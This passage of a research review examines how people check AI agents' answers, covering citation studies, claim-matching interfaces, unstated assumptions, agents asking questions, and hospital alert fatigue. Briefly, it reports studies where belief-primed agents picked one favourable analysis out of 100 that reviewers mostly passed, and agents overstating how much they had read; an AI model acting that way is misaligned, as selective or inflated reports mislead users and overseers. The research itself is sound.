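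Xu and colleagues describe two later studies of lost traffic. In a randomized field experiment, AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%, and the other study found about 15% less traffic to English Wikipedia articles. Neither figure measures how often people opened the sources an overview cited. Pew's 1% is more direct evidence, but it is nearly two years old and concerns quick searches, not long research reports.

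Some answers aren't worth the time to check, so a low rate of checking doesn't always mean that users are careless. But a company cannot assume that users will find citation errors just because it provides links.

### What citations do to trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. The answers came with no citations, one, or five. Some participants got citations to pages from a web search for the answer, and others got citations to random pages from other people's questions. On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five.

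Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raised trust, but their figures support this only weakly. In their statistical model, including citations adds 0.394 points to trust, and 0.268 is subtracted if the citations are random, so random citations score only 0.126 points higher than none. They report no overall test of this difference, and a rough calculation from the group sizes gives a 95% interval that includes zero.

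The lower trust in random citations is hard to explain. Citations appeared as plain numbers, and participants saw a citation's web address only if they moved the mouse over its number, which they did for 10% of the answers. For the other 90%, random and valid citations looked identical. Even if seeing an irrelevant address lowered trust by a full point, the average would fall by only 0.1. Chance differences between the groups may account for much of the remaining difference in trust, and the analysis underestimates the role of chance because it treats each person's ten ratings as independent. The overall effect of citations is therefore also less certain than it looks.

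Participants who checked a citation trusted the answer less. Checking may have raised doubts, or people who already doubted the answer may have been more likely to check. The experiment also didn't record which answers were right, so it can't show whether citations helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones.

### What sources do to decisions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether lungs or skin contain more water. A simulated AI answered each question and was right half the time. Its answer came alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both. The last column of the table applies the same rates to a hypothetical AI that is right 90% of the time.

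| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct decisions in the experiment | Correct decisions if the AI were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But when answers came with sources alone, people still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so the AI's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones.

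Sources alone led to the most correct decisions in the experiment. But if people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, one that was right 90% of the time, the combination would do better because people accept more right answers with it.

Sources also raised confidence in both right and wrong answers. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, people's confidence in their own final answer averaged 5.4 out of 7 with sources and 4.9 without.

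Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. On average, people opened at least one source in 26% of the tasks that offered sources. The rate was 64% in a smaller study by the same team, in which 16 people used ChatGPT and thought aloud in front of a researcher. Being watched probably makes people more diligent.

When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but opened none and 19.5% for those without sources. People chose whether to click, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Taken at face value, these figures imply that a little under half of the improvement with sources came from tasks in which nobody opened one. Perhaps seeing the links made some people reconsider, but the experiment can't establish that.

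The sources in this experiment were unusually helpful. They were all real and relevant, and mostly accurate, so when an answer was wrong, they often contradicted it. Forty-five participants wrote that they had gone against the AI when its sources contradicted its answer. If an agent takes a wrong price from an old page and cites that page, the user sees no conflict between the answer and its source.

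### PaperTrail

A more detailed display might help if people overlook ordinary links. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that breaks an AI's answer into single claims and matches each to evidence in scientific papers. Microsoft's cited-text display linked phrases to evidence too, but PaperTrail also shows what the answer left out.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, splits the papers into separate claims in advance, and software finds sentences that resemble each claim and stores them as possible evidence. When a user asks a question, the model writes an answer, splits it into claims, selects the papers' claims that are relevant to the question, and matches the two lists by meaning. The user can click a claim in the answer to see the matching claim and its evidence. Teal cards show the papers' claims that the answer includes, red cards show relevant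 claims that it omits, and a bar shows the share included.

Twenty-six scientists and engineers at NASA used PaperTrail for one task and a simpler interface for another. In the simpler interface, clicking a sentence showed the source passage word for word. The study therefore compares PaperTrail's detailed claim matching with linked passages, not with answers without sources.

Each task started from an AI-written draft of about 300 words on four papers about Mars missions. One draft combined the papers' findings, and the other defended one of the papers against criticism. Participants could question the AI in a chat window and had about 20 minutes to improve the draft. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured how much of the AI's text each person kept:

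text kept = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced) / (words in the longer version).

The count ignores common words such as "the". A score of 1 means that the person changed nothing.

| | Linked passages | PaperTrail | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, 1 to 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Text kept, 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Confidence in the edited text, 1 to 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.53 |
| Workload | 4.10 | 4.12 | 0.84 |
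| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |

PaperTrail lowered trust by 0.44 standard deviations, a moderate effect, but people kept about as much AI text as before. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a real change in how much text they kept. If each person's two scores had a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval for that change would run from about 8 percentage points less to 12 points more.

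The measure also reflects little of the quality of the edits. If an editor corrects six wrong figures in a draft with 180 words that count, the score is 1 − 6/180 = 0.97, almost the same as for someone who changed nothing. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not judge the edited texts, so PaperTrail users may have made better corrections without making more of them.

### Why lower trust did not change the editing

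Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning the new interface may have taken attention away from the writing. The low usability ratings are consistent with this, as are participants' complaints about clutter and slow responses, which took around 90 seconds for questions that weren't prepared in advance. But workload was practically the same with both interfaces. More than half of the participants mentioned a lack of time, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The time limit applied to both interfaces, so it explains the result only if people using PaperTrail noticed problems but had no time to fix them.

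They also suggest that people may have trusted PaperTrail to warn them of problems, which would have offset their lower trust in the AI itself. If so, people who rated PaperTrail's usability highly should have kept more of the text. The correlation between usability ratings and the amount of text kept was only 0.16 with PaperTrail, too small to distinguish from zero in a group of this size, compared with 0.50 with the simpler interface. This is only indirect evidence against the explanation, because nobody measured trust in the interface separately.

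The paper's remaining explanation is that PaperTrail reassured some people and alarmed others, so the effects cancelled out. The spread of trust ratings hardly changed, which doesn't suggest a split. Scores for how much text people kept did become more spread out, with the standard deviation rising from 0.21 to 0.29, as it would if some people edited more and others less. The correlation between trust and text kept also fell, from 0.57 to 0.06. These patterns make the explanation plausible, but 26 people are too few to confirm it.

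Another reason may be that PaperTrail checked the answers in the chat window, while participants edited a separate draft with no markings on it. A red card could show that a chat answer had left out a finding, but it didn't show which sentence of the draft to change. A participant could reasonably trust the AI less and still have no particular correction to make. An experiment could test this by marking unsupported claims in the draft itself.

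The lower trust may not have been deserved either. Any short answer omits most of what four papers contain, so red cards would appear even beside a good answer. Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't establish how many errors the drafts or the chat answers contained, so they can't tell whether people became better at judging the AI or only more suspicious of it.

### What a link can show

By opening a link, a reader can catch claims that the source doesn't support. One AI Overview in Xu and colleagues' sample described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, but according to the cited text, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. In Agnoli and colleagues' sample, an overview included advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which appeared in none of the cited pages.

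An outdated passage is harder to catch because it may match the answer. Xu and colleagues describe an overview that put the end of the 2026 Oscars at around 10:30 p.m. One source gave that time, but for the 2025 ceremony. Their checker still classed the claim as supported, though only loosely. Last year's aquarium prices could pass a similar check if the reader didn't look at the date.

A link also can't show users that the agent missed a better source, because it leads only to the page the agent cited. For the health questions, Google's overviews cited only 44% of the pages among the first five ordinary search results. They relied more on commercial health sites and less on hospitals and government services. But for general searches, Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in overviews had higher credibility ratings than the ordinary results.

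An agent's ability to find the right sources is separate from its ability to support its claims with them. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a small research agent and found that the cited sources supported at most 58% of its claims, whether the agent found the sources itself or was given the correct ones. The agent's own searches limited its coverage of the correct sources to about 40%, which better citation writing would not improve.

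The cited page may be unreliable. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) describes an audit in which a detector labelled about 16% of 19,154 cited pages as AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, and an AI-written page can be accurate. But if an AI wrote the page without checking anything, citing it adds no independent evidence for the answer.

These limits help explain why an answer's accuracy may not match how well its sources support it. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians. The share of supported statements was almost unrelated to the grades for accuracy and completeness (a correlation of 0.01), and overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. Most of the accuracy points that overviews lost were for omitted content, which no link in the answer would reveal.

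Doctors who check AI-written notes and summaries face the same limits. Abridge, whose software drafts notes from recorded medical visits, links phrases in a note to the part of the conversation they came from. A doctor can use these links to catch a symptom the patient never mentioned. But suppose an AI summary of a patient's records lists a blood thinner and links to a note from March, when a later note from June records that a doctor stopped the drug. The March note supports the summary, so only someone who knows about the June note would see the error.

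## Assumptions, missing information and paths not taken

A teacher asks an agent what aquarium tickets would cost for six adults and 50 children aged seven to nine. The teacher reviews the agent's actions, confirms that its price matches the aquarium's website and fits the budget, and tells it to buy the tickets. When the class arrives, it owes a surcharge because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state.

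*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) uses this imagined trip to distinguish two kinds of valid answer. (Grunde-McLaughlin also led the Magentic-UI studies, with a different team.) An answer is valid for the task if it meets every condition stated in the request. It is valid for the user if it also fits the facts and preferences that the request left out. The resident price was valid for the task, so even an agent that made no mistakes could have returned it.

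The teacher could not have found the problem by checking the source, because the resident price is a real price on the right page. They needed to know that the price depended on where the children lived.

The parent's question about annual passes has the same gap, although there the agent made the opposite assumption and treated a Washington family as visitors. The youth price is also missing. The agent could find that by searching more, since it is in the aquarium's ticket calendar, but only the parent can say where the family lives. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* that research agents should learn to distinguish gaps they can fill by searching from gaps only the user can fill.

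### How often agents notice a gap

Wen and colleagues began with real questions that three junior researchers asked a research agent called DR Tulu over two weeks. When an answer disappointed them, the junior researchers reworded the question and asked again. In 176 of 203 such cases, the final wording included information missing from the first. The first version lacked a limit such as a place or period in 45% of the 176 cases, a precise term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%.

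The team then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing tests and gave both versions to three agents. With all of that information removed, the agents' scores for meeting the original need fell by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the test. A large drop was inevitable, because the graders scored these answers against the full questions, which the agents had not seen when writing them. The more useful finding is that citation quality barely changed. The share of cited documents that supported their claims went from 70.9% to 68.8% for an agent built on GPT-5.4 and from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu, and neither change was statistically significant.

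One question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the question didn't mention surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A reader who opened the sources would still have found real evidence about the right drug.

The agents seldom pointed out that something was missing. With the vaguest questions, they showed no sign of noticing in 48% to 93% of runs, and they asked the user about it in at most 18%. Two of the three agents were small models and the third was no longer current by late 2026, so newer agents may do better.

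Sometimes an agent noticed the gap, stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four conditions, those answers lost more quality than answers from agents that noticed nothing. Agents may notice a gap mostly when it is large, so stating the assumption probably did no harm in itself. But nobody was there to read the assumption and correct it, so stating it could not improve the answer.

### Sound methods, opposite conclusions

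The effect of an agent's unstated choices can be measured most clearly in data analysis, because the results are numbers. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran about 5,000 analyses with AI agents. Every agent that worked on a question had the same data, hypothesis and quantity to estimate. One question was whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin.

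An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs for faulty methods. Results from the rest still varied widely, and on a question about television news and political views, even the direction of the effect differed. The agents had chosen different control variables, statistical models and ways of combining survey years. Some of the spread came from the prompts, because certain agents received instructions to doubt the hypothesis or to look for support.

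Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether a reviewer would catch such choices. They gave agents opposing beliefs, for example about immigration, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and reported one. Agents with pro-immigration beliefs tended to find that immigration raises support for the welfare state, and those with anti-immigration beliefs tended to find that it lowers support. A smaller gap remained after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real effect.

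An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%). People with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field reviewed 40 of the reports, with three reviewers for each, and a majority of the reviewers passed 31 of them. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, so passing is a loose standard. They also saw only a summary of the one reported model, much as a reader of a published paper does, and the summary didn't show the other 99.

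### One analysis against three or nine

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether people judge a result differently when they can see the alternatives. They recruited 48 people who knew some statistics but could not have worked out the alternatives themselves. Each person considered whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and whether larger groups of capuchin monkeys win more fights.

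Participants first marked the relationship they expected on a scale, along with a range of plausible values. They then saw results they believed an AI had generated, and marked their belief again. For one question they saw a single analysis, always the one with the lowest or highest result of nine. For the other, half saw three analyses (the lowest, the median and the highest) and half saw all nine, lined up above a grid of the choices made in each.

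The main measure was the Weight of Advice, which is how far a person moves towards a displayed result:

Weight of Advice = (final belief − initial belief) / (displayed result − initial belief).

If someone starts at 1, sees a result of 5 and ends at 4, the weight is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the result, and 1 means they adopted it. When people saw several results, the researchers used the highest or lowest one, depending on which way the person had moved.

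| Outcome | Several analyses compared with one | Effect size (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the extreme result | 0.28 lower | −0.63 (−0.99 to −0.24) |
| Distance of final belief from the median result | 0.95 smaller, in standardised units | −0.38 (−0.76 to 0.00) |
| Width of the stated range | 2% of the scale wider | 0.09 (−0.23 to 0.39) |
| Time spent reviewing | 138 seconds longer | 0.96 (0.68 to 1.25) |
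| Mental load from the task, 1 to 9 | 0.67 higher | 0.40 (0.10 to 0.70) |
| Mental load from the display, 1 to 9 | 0.41 higher | 0.31 (−0.06 to 0.67) |
| Effort that helps learning, 1 to 9 | 0.18 higher | 0.17 (−0.17 to 0.50) |

With the average reduction of 0.28, the person in the example would give the extreme result a weight of 0.47 and end at about 2.9 instead of 4. The measure can give extreme weights when someone's first belief is close to the displayed result. For example, a person who starts at 4.8, sees 5 and ends at 4 gets a weight of −4. The researchers dropped values below −0.5 or above 1.5, which they had not planned to do when they registered the study.

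People moved towards the middle, but there is little sign that they became less certain. Seven participants said they widened their uncertainty, five said they settled on the median, and four said they had looked for the single correct analysis.

Nine analyses had no clear advantage over three. The weight on the extreme result was slightly lower with nine (−0.20, interval from −0.74 to 0.34), and the intervals for all other comparisons between the two groups also included zero. With only 24 people in each group, the study could have missed a real difference in either direction.

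The alternatives could help a lot in this study because the single analysis was always an extreme one. If an agent reported a typical result, there would be less to correct. Experts had also written the alternatives in advance. In a real product, an agent would have to generate them, and it might offer poor ones or leave out the one that matters.

A larger difference between this experiment and the teacher's problem is that the participants had no private facts that made one analysis right for them. All nine analyses estimated the same relationship, so moving towards the median was sensible, whereas a ticket price halfway between the resident and visitor rates would be wrong for a family from Tacoma. The study therefore cannot show whether people pick the option that fits their own situation.

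The study shows that people rarely think of alternatives unaided. When the researchers asked participants what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific different variable or model. Another ten wanted to change the variables or the model in some general way, including one who said, "I'm not sure what exactly those would entail". A product that shows one answer and relies on the user to question it depends on something most of these participants did not do, even though they had some training.

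### Listing decisions during the run

An agent's choices are easier to change while it is still working. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of agents about what they do during waits of up to several minutes. Ten said they often watched for mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. Most found the trace hard to follow, and one participant without a technical background said, "I basically trust it."

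The team built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat. A separate AI model reads the conversation, the trace and the unfinished work, and lists choices the agent made that the user never specified, such as a formula for how many dishes a party needs. Clicking a choice shows the code or text behind it. The panel also suggests ideas to explore and has its own chat, which cannot change the agent's work.

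Sixteen people each did two tasks, one with Sidecar and one without. Half made short videos and half built small web tools. A typical wait lasted a little over a minute in both conditions. People spent 13% of the waiting time on other browser tabs with Sidecar and 35% without it. With Sidecar, they felt more involved in the agent's work (a median of 5 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.5) and considered more alternatives that they would not have thought of alone (6, up from 4). Reported mental demand also rose, from 2.5 to 5.

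With Sidecar, six participants noticed unwanted decisions before the run finished. One, who was building a game, saw what kind of game the agent was making and said, "maybe I want something else and I was able to intervene". Without Sidecar, the same person had understood the agent's work only when the finished screen appeared.

Pu and colleagues measured attention and involvement but did not measure whether people judged the agent's work correctly, so Sidecar has no detection rate. Time on other tabs is ambiguous because some participants spent it answering their managers and others spent it shopping. Each person used the panel for about 15 minutes, and five said they were interested partly because it was new. The study tested the list of decisions, the suggestions and the chat together, so the list's own contribution is unknown.

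### Decisions the user can judge

One participant in the Sidecar study, a designer who does not write code, was building a tool for assigning dishes to guests at a shared meal. The panel listed real gaps in her instructions about the algorithm for choosing dishes, but she found them irrelevant. "I just wanted a sign-up list with menu suggestions," she said. She would have preferred to know where the agent got its spacing and font.

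She would probably still have cared if the algorithm could give two guests the same dish. The panel showed the choice of algorithm in programming terms, but she had deliberately left the programming to the agent. "Two guests may be given the same dessert" describes the same choice by its effect, which a person can accept or reject without knowing anything about algorithms. Similarly, "assumes all 56 people live in Washington" is more useful to the teacher than "used resident pricing", because the teacher knows where the class lives but may not know who counts as a resident.

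*Asking What Matters*, a study of questions that programming agents ask, supports the same principle. It identifies two properties of a useful question: the missing information affects whether the task succeeds, and the user can realistically supply it. A small model trained on both properties matched GPT-5's success rate while asking 41% fewer questions. The users were simulated, so the result is weak evidence of how real people would respond.

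### Asking, listing or showing the difference

An agent that meets an unsettled choice can ask the user first, decide and list the assumption, or show how the answer would change. Suppose visitors pay $5 more per ticket than residents. The teacher could then see any of these:

| Approach | What the teacher sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first | "Does everyone in the group live in Washington?" | Interrupts, and the agent has to recognise the gap |
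| Decide and list | "Assumes that everyone lives in Washington" | The teacher may not read it or know that it affects the price |
| Show the difference | "Add $5 for each person from outside Washington" | Takes extra work and becomes unwieldy with many choices |

Asking for missing information has the best evidence behind it, though mostly from programming. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) removed information from software tasks and let agents ask for it. A single agent solved 61.2% of the tasks. A pair of agents, one checking for missing information while the other wrote the code, solved 69.4%. According to a blog summary of the paper, *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), the agent solved 54.8% when it could not ask and 70.4% when it had full instructions. The pair therefore recovered 14.6 of the 15.6 percentage points lost when information was missing.

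That pair, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked questions on 69% of the tasks, averaging about three on each of those. A version built on Kimi K2.6 also solved 69.4% of the tasks, but it asked questions on 87% of the tasks and averaged almost nine, a difference users would notice.

Unneeded questions are hard to eliminate without losing correct results. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) describes an agent that sets up engineering calculations from written instructions. Letting the agent ask questions corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but it also asked 45 questions about tasks whose instructions were already complete. When it could ask only about items it had labelled as assumed, it asked none of those 45 questions, but three correct results were lost because it did not ask about the items it had labelled.

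Agents also tend to ask questions that are easy to put into words. The programming agents in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) asked questions more often when the instructions did not say which item to act on, such as which of several failed workspaces to delete. They did not ask more often when the purpose was vague or when a mistake could do more damage.

Some questions only come up partway through a task. The tasks in *HiL Bench*, a test of whether agents know when to ask, contain gaps that an agent can find only by starting the work. None of the leading models tested recovered more than a fraction of the performance it had with full information. The teacher's agent, likewise, may not learn that residency matters until it opens the ticket page, and by then the teacher may be doing something else.

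A rough rule can settle when to interrupt. Let *q* be the chance that the assumption is wrong for this user, *L* the loss if it stands, *n* the chance that the user would notice and correct it in a list, and *c* the extra cost of answering a question. Asking is better than listing when

*c* < *q*(1 − *n*)*L*.

If there is a 20% chance that the class lives outside the state, the surcharge for 56 people would be $280, and the teacher has an even chance of noticing the assumption in a list, then the expected loss from listing the assumption instead of asking is 0.2 × 0.5 × $280 = $28. That easily justifies a question that takes ten seconds. With the same probabilities, a choice that could cost the user 50 cents has an expected loss of 5 cents, so a line in a list is enough.

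OpenAI used similar reasoning in its 2025 guidance for its models. In the version quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), it warned that trivial questions can waste the user's time and that stating an assumption the user can correct may work better. It advised more care when a mistake would be hard to reverse, as with a financial transaction. OpenAI reorganised the guidance in October 2026.

A list of assumptions takes the user little effort to read, and the checklist in the Magentic-UI studies included one. But an agent can list only the assumptions it has recognised, and Wen and colleagues found that agents usually recognised none. Using a second model, as Sidecar does, is one possible remedy, although that model can miss assumptions too.

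Showing the difference does something the other approaches cannot, which is to tell the user whether a choice matters. In the parent's case, four visits for the two adults alone cost $374.16 at the listed $46.77 a ticket, more than the $249 pass. The pass therefore saves money whatever the youth ticket costs, and an agent could add that to its answer in one sentence. For two visits, the pass pays off only if

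2(2 × $46.77 + *y*) > $249,

which means a youth price *y* above $30.96. "The pass is worth it if a youth ticket costs more than about $31" is more useful than either a guessed saving or a bare warning that the price is an estimate, because the parent now knows exactly what to look up.

The approach is harder to use when there are many choices. Five choices with two options each have 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Changing one choice at a time needs only six calculations, including the original, but it misses cases where two choices affect the recommendation only when both are changed. The agent could leave out any choice that never changes the recommendation, as long as it has calculated the alternatives.

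For data analysis, Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, which is the probability that a reasonable analysis would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. If 4 of 100 equally reasonable analyses did so, the m-value would be 0.04. They applied it to an earlier study in which teams of human researchers had analysed immigration data, and found that 13.5% of the reported analyses had an m-value below 0.05, compared with about 5% expected if the teams had picked their analyses at random. AI agents generated the analyses used for comparison, so the m-value depends on which ones those agents considered. It also shows users how extreme a result is relative to the alternatives, but not which alternative is most suitable.

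None of these studies compared the three approaches on the same task. Until someone does, the choice depends on how serious a mistake would be and who has the missing information. The agent should ask before it buys the teacher's tickets. If the teacher only wants an estimate for a budget meeting, the line about adding $5 per person is enough and avoids interrupting the teacher with a question.

### "Not found" and "found to be false"

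Suppose the teacher also asks whether the aquarium has a discount for schools, and the agent answers, "There is no school discount." The agent may have read on the aquarium's website that schools pay full price. It may instead have looked at two pages that did not mention schools, or tried and failed to open the page for group bookings. The teacher should stop looking in the first case but should probably phone the aquarium in the other two.

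Even careful work can easily merge contradictory and inconclusive evidence. Bertran and colleagues had each AI analyst label its hypothesis "supported" or "not supported", and the second label covered both kinds of evidence. This makes thousands of runs easier to count, but a person who received one such report could take "not supported" to mean that the analysis had disproved the hypothesis.

How much a failed search reveals depends on how good the search was. Let *p* be the chance, before searching, that the discount exists, and *s* the chance that the search would find it if it did. Assuming that the agent never reports a discount that doesn't exist, the chance that there is one after an empty search is

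*p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*).

The answer "no discount found" reads the same whether the search would find nine discounts in ten or only three in ten. If *p* is 50%, that answer lowers the chance that a discount exists to about 9% in the first case. In the second, it lowers the chance only to 41%, so the teacher has learned very little.

Users therefore need to know where the agent looked and what it failed to open. Smyth and colleagues found that agents often overstate how much they have read, so software should take this information from the log. The teacher might then read: "The ticket page and the visitor page do not mention a school discount. The group booking page did not load." The teacher would know to try the group booking page.

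## What hospital alerts show about repeated warnings

A message that the group booking page did not load is useful only if the teacher reads it. If the agent adds several of these messages to every answer and most turn out not to matter, the teacher may stop reading them. Experiments with agents usually last an hour or two, which is too short to show whether this happens. But hospitals have more than twenty years of records on how doctors respond to warnings about the drugs they prescribe.

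### From a rule to an override

Suppose a doctor wants to prescribe the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient who already takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The combination makes bleeding much more likely. The hospital's ordering software has a database of rules, often bought from a specialist company, and one rule lists this pair of drugs and how severe the interaction is. When the doctor selects the antibiotic, the software finds the warfarin in the patient's record and opens a pop-up warning.

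According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, drug interaction pop-ups describe the interaction and its possible harm, and often recommend monitoring the patient, changing the dose or stopping a drug. The doctor can cancel or change the order, or override the alert by dismissing it and proceeding with the order unchanged, sometimes after picking a reason from a list.

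Both the alert rule and the patient's data can cause false alarms. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes the allergy alerts at a large hospital in Alabama. The software there raises an alert if the new drug is on the patient's allergy list, belongs to the same class as a listed drug, or belongs to a group that might cause a similar reaction. Only 9.7% of the alerts in 2023 were exact matches with a listed drug.

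The allergy list may be wrong too. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of patients whose records listed a penicillin intolerance despite a negative skin test. Of the 55 who returned to the medical centre within a year, 20 had a penicillin allergy on their record again without a proper reason.

### Where the figure of 49–96% comes from

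Papers about alerts often state that doctors override 49% to 96% of them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017), for example, gives this range as what happens in practice. The range comes from a 2006 review of 17 papers, only nine of which contained override rates. Van der Sijs reprints the review as a chapter of *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009).

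Each end of the range is the rate for one type of alert, not for all the alerts in a hospital. The 49% is the lowest override rate for alerts about definite drug allergies at a Boston hospital, where the rate rose to 73% over five years. The 96% comes from primary care practices in Boston and covers only alerts about interactions of medium severity. The range also leaves out some lower figures from the same nine papers. Doctors at one hospital overrode 27% of alerts about serious overdoses, which the review mentions as an exception, and doctors at another overrode 48% of correct alerts about doses for patients with kidney disease.

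*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a later review by Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2% in 23 studies. Newer figures are mostly near the top of that range or above it. Doctors at the Alabama hospital overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that staff at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts. The software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients, which probably helps explain why staff dismissed so many.

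Doctors can override alerts almost as often when alerts are rare. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers two years at a Belgian hospital, where the software raised 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions, fewer than one per 100 prescriptions. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them. They may also have seen other kinds of alert, but the number of alerts is unlikely to fully explain the overrides.

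### Overrides that were right

Overriding an alert is often the correct decision. The patient may have taken the two drugs together for years, or the doctor may already plan to monitor the patient's blood. Van der Sijs's review found three studies of harm after overrides, in which patients had adverse events after 2.3% to 6% of overrides. Two of the studies also assessed whether the harm was preventable. Preventable harm followed 0.8% of overrides in one and none in the other.

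In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts, mostly pharmacists, judged whether overrides were appropriate by checking the patient's chart and the doctor's stated reason against guidelines. The ranges below come from the individual studies, and some differ slightly from those in the review's summary.

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate | Studies that judged them |
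|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% | 7 |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% | 2 |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% | 3 |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–84% | 8 |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% | 4 |

Most overrides of allergy and duplicate alerts were therefore right, which makes these alerts good candidates for revision. The figures for interaction alerts are much harder to interpret because the criteria differed between studies, although experts within each study usually agreed. In two studies of outpatient prescribing from 2009 to 2011, experts judged 12% and 68% of interaction overrides appropriate. Differences in the criteria may explain as much of that gap as differences in doctors' behaviour.

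The 68% comes from *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which examined eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often. Even these prescribers were right to override about two-thirds of the time. Some of their inappropriate overrides put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage to the heart.

It is therefore hard to tell from an override rate alone whether people are paying attention. It is more useful to compare how they treat important and unimportant alerts. Doctors in Alabama hardly treated them differently, overriding 98.5% of alerts when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening and 98.9% when it was not. In 70% of all alerts, the patient had received the drug before, which is often a good reason to override. But doctors overrode 98.8% of alerts even when the records showed no earlier dose.

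Doctors there told Masud and colleagues that they often expected a false alarm and picked a meaningless reason, such as the default. The most common recorded reason, at 43%, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", but that record can't show whether anyone took them.

### Overload and desensitisation

Alert fatigue means that people respond less to alerts as the alerts become numerous or repetitive. Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for it. One is cognitive overload, in which people receive so much information that they lack the time or attention to pick out what matters. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less to a particular alert the more often they have seen it. A hospital should remove uninformative alerts if the cause is overload, and could retire old alerts or change how they look if the cause is desensitisation.

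The data came from 112 primary care clinicians (93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of health centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, they received about 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies, and nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care such as vaccinations. The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. Because clinicians accepted so few drug alerts, most of the evidence comes from the reminders.

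| Difference between clinicians | Difference in the share of reminders accepted | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower | 18% to 40% lower |
| 5 percentage points more repeats for the same patient | 10% lower | 5% to 14% lower |
| 100 more visits a year | 1% higher | 0% to 2% higher |
| One more drug alert per visit | 91% higher | 39% to 164% higher |

The first two rows fit the overload explanation, and the third suggests that a busy schedule alone doesn't make people ignore reminders. The last row is hard to reconcile with that explanation, because drug alerts should add to the overload. Ancker and colleagues suspect that clinicians with more drug alerts had patients who took more drugs and differed in other ways.

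Overrides of repeated reminders are also hard to interpret. About a quarter of the reminders had already gone to the same clinician for the same patient that year. When the clinician had overridden the first one, they overrode 87.9% of the later ones, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it. Some clinicians were probably tired of the reminder, but others had presumably made a decision and had no reason to change it.

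To test for desensitisation, the team followed six new reminders from their first month. If desensitisation were occurring, acceptance of each reminder should have started high and then fallen. This happened with only one, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because patients who came in late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere.
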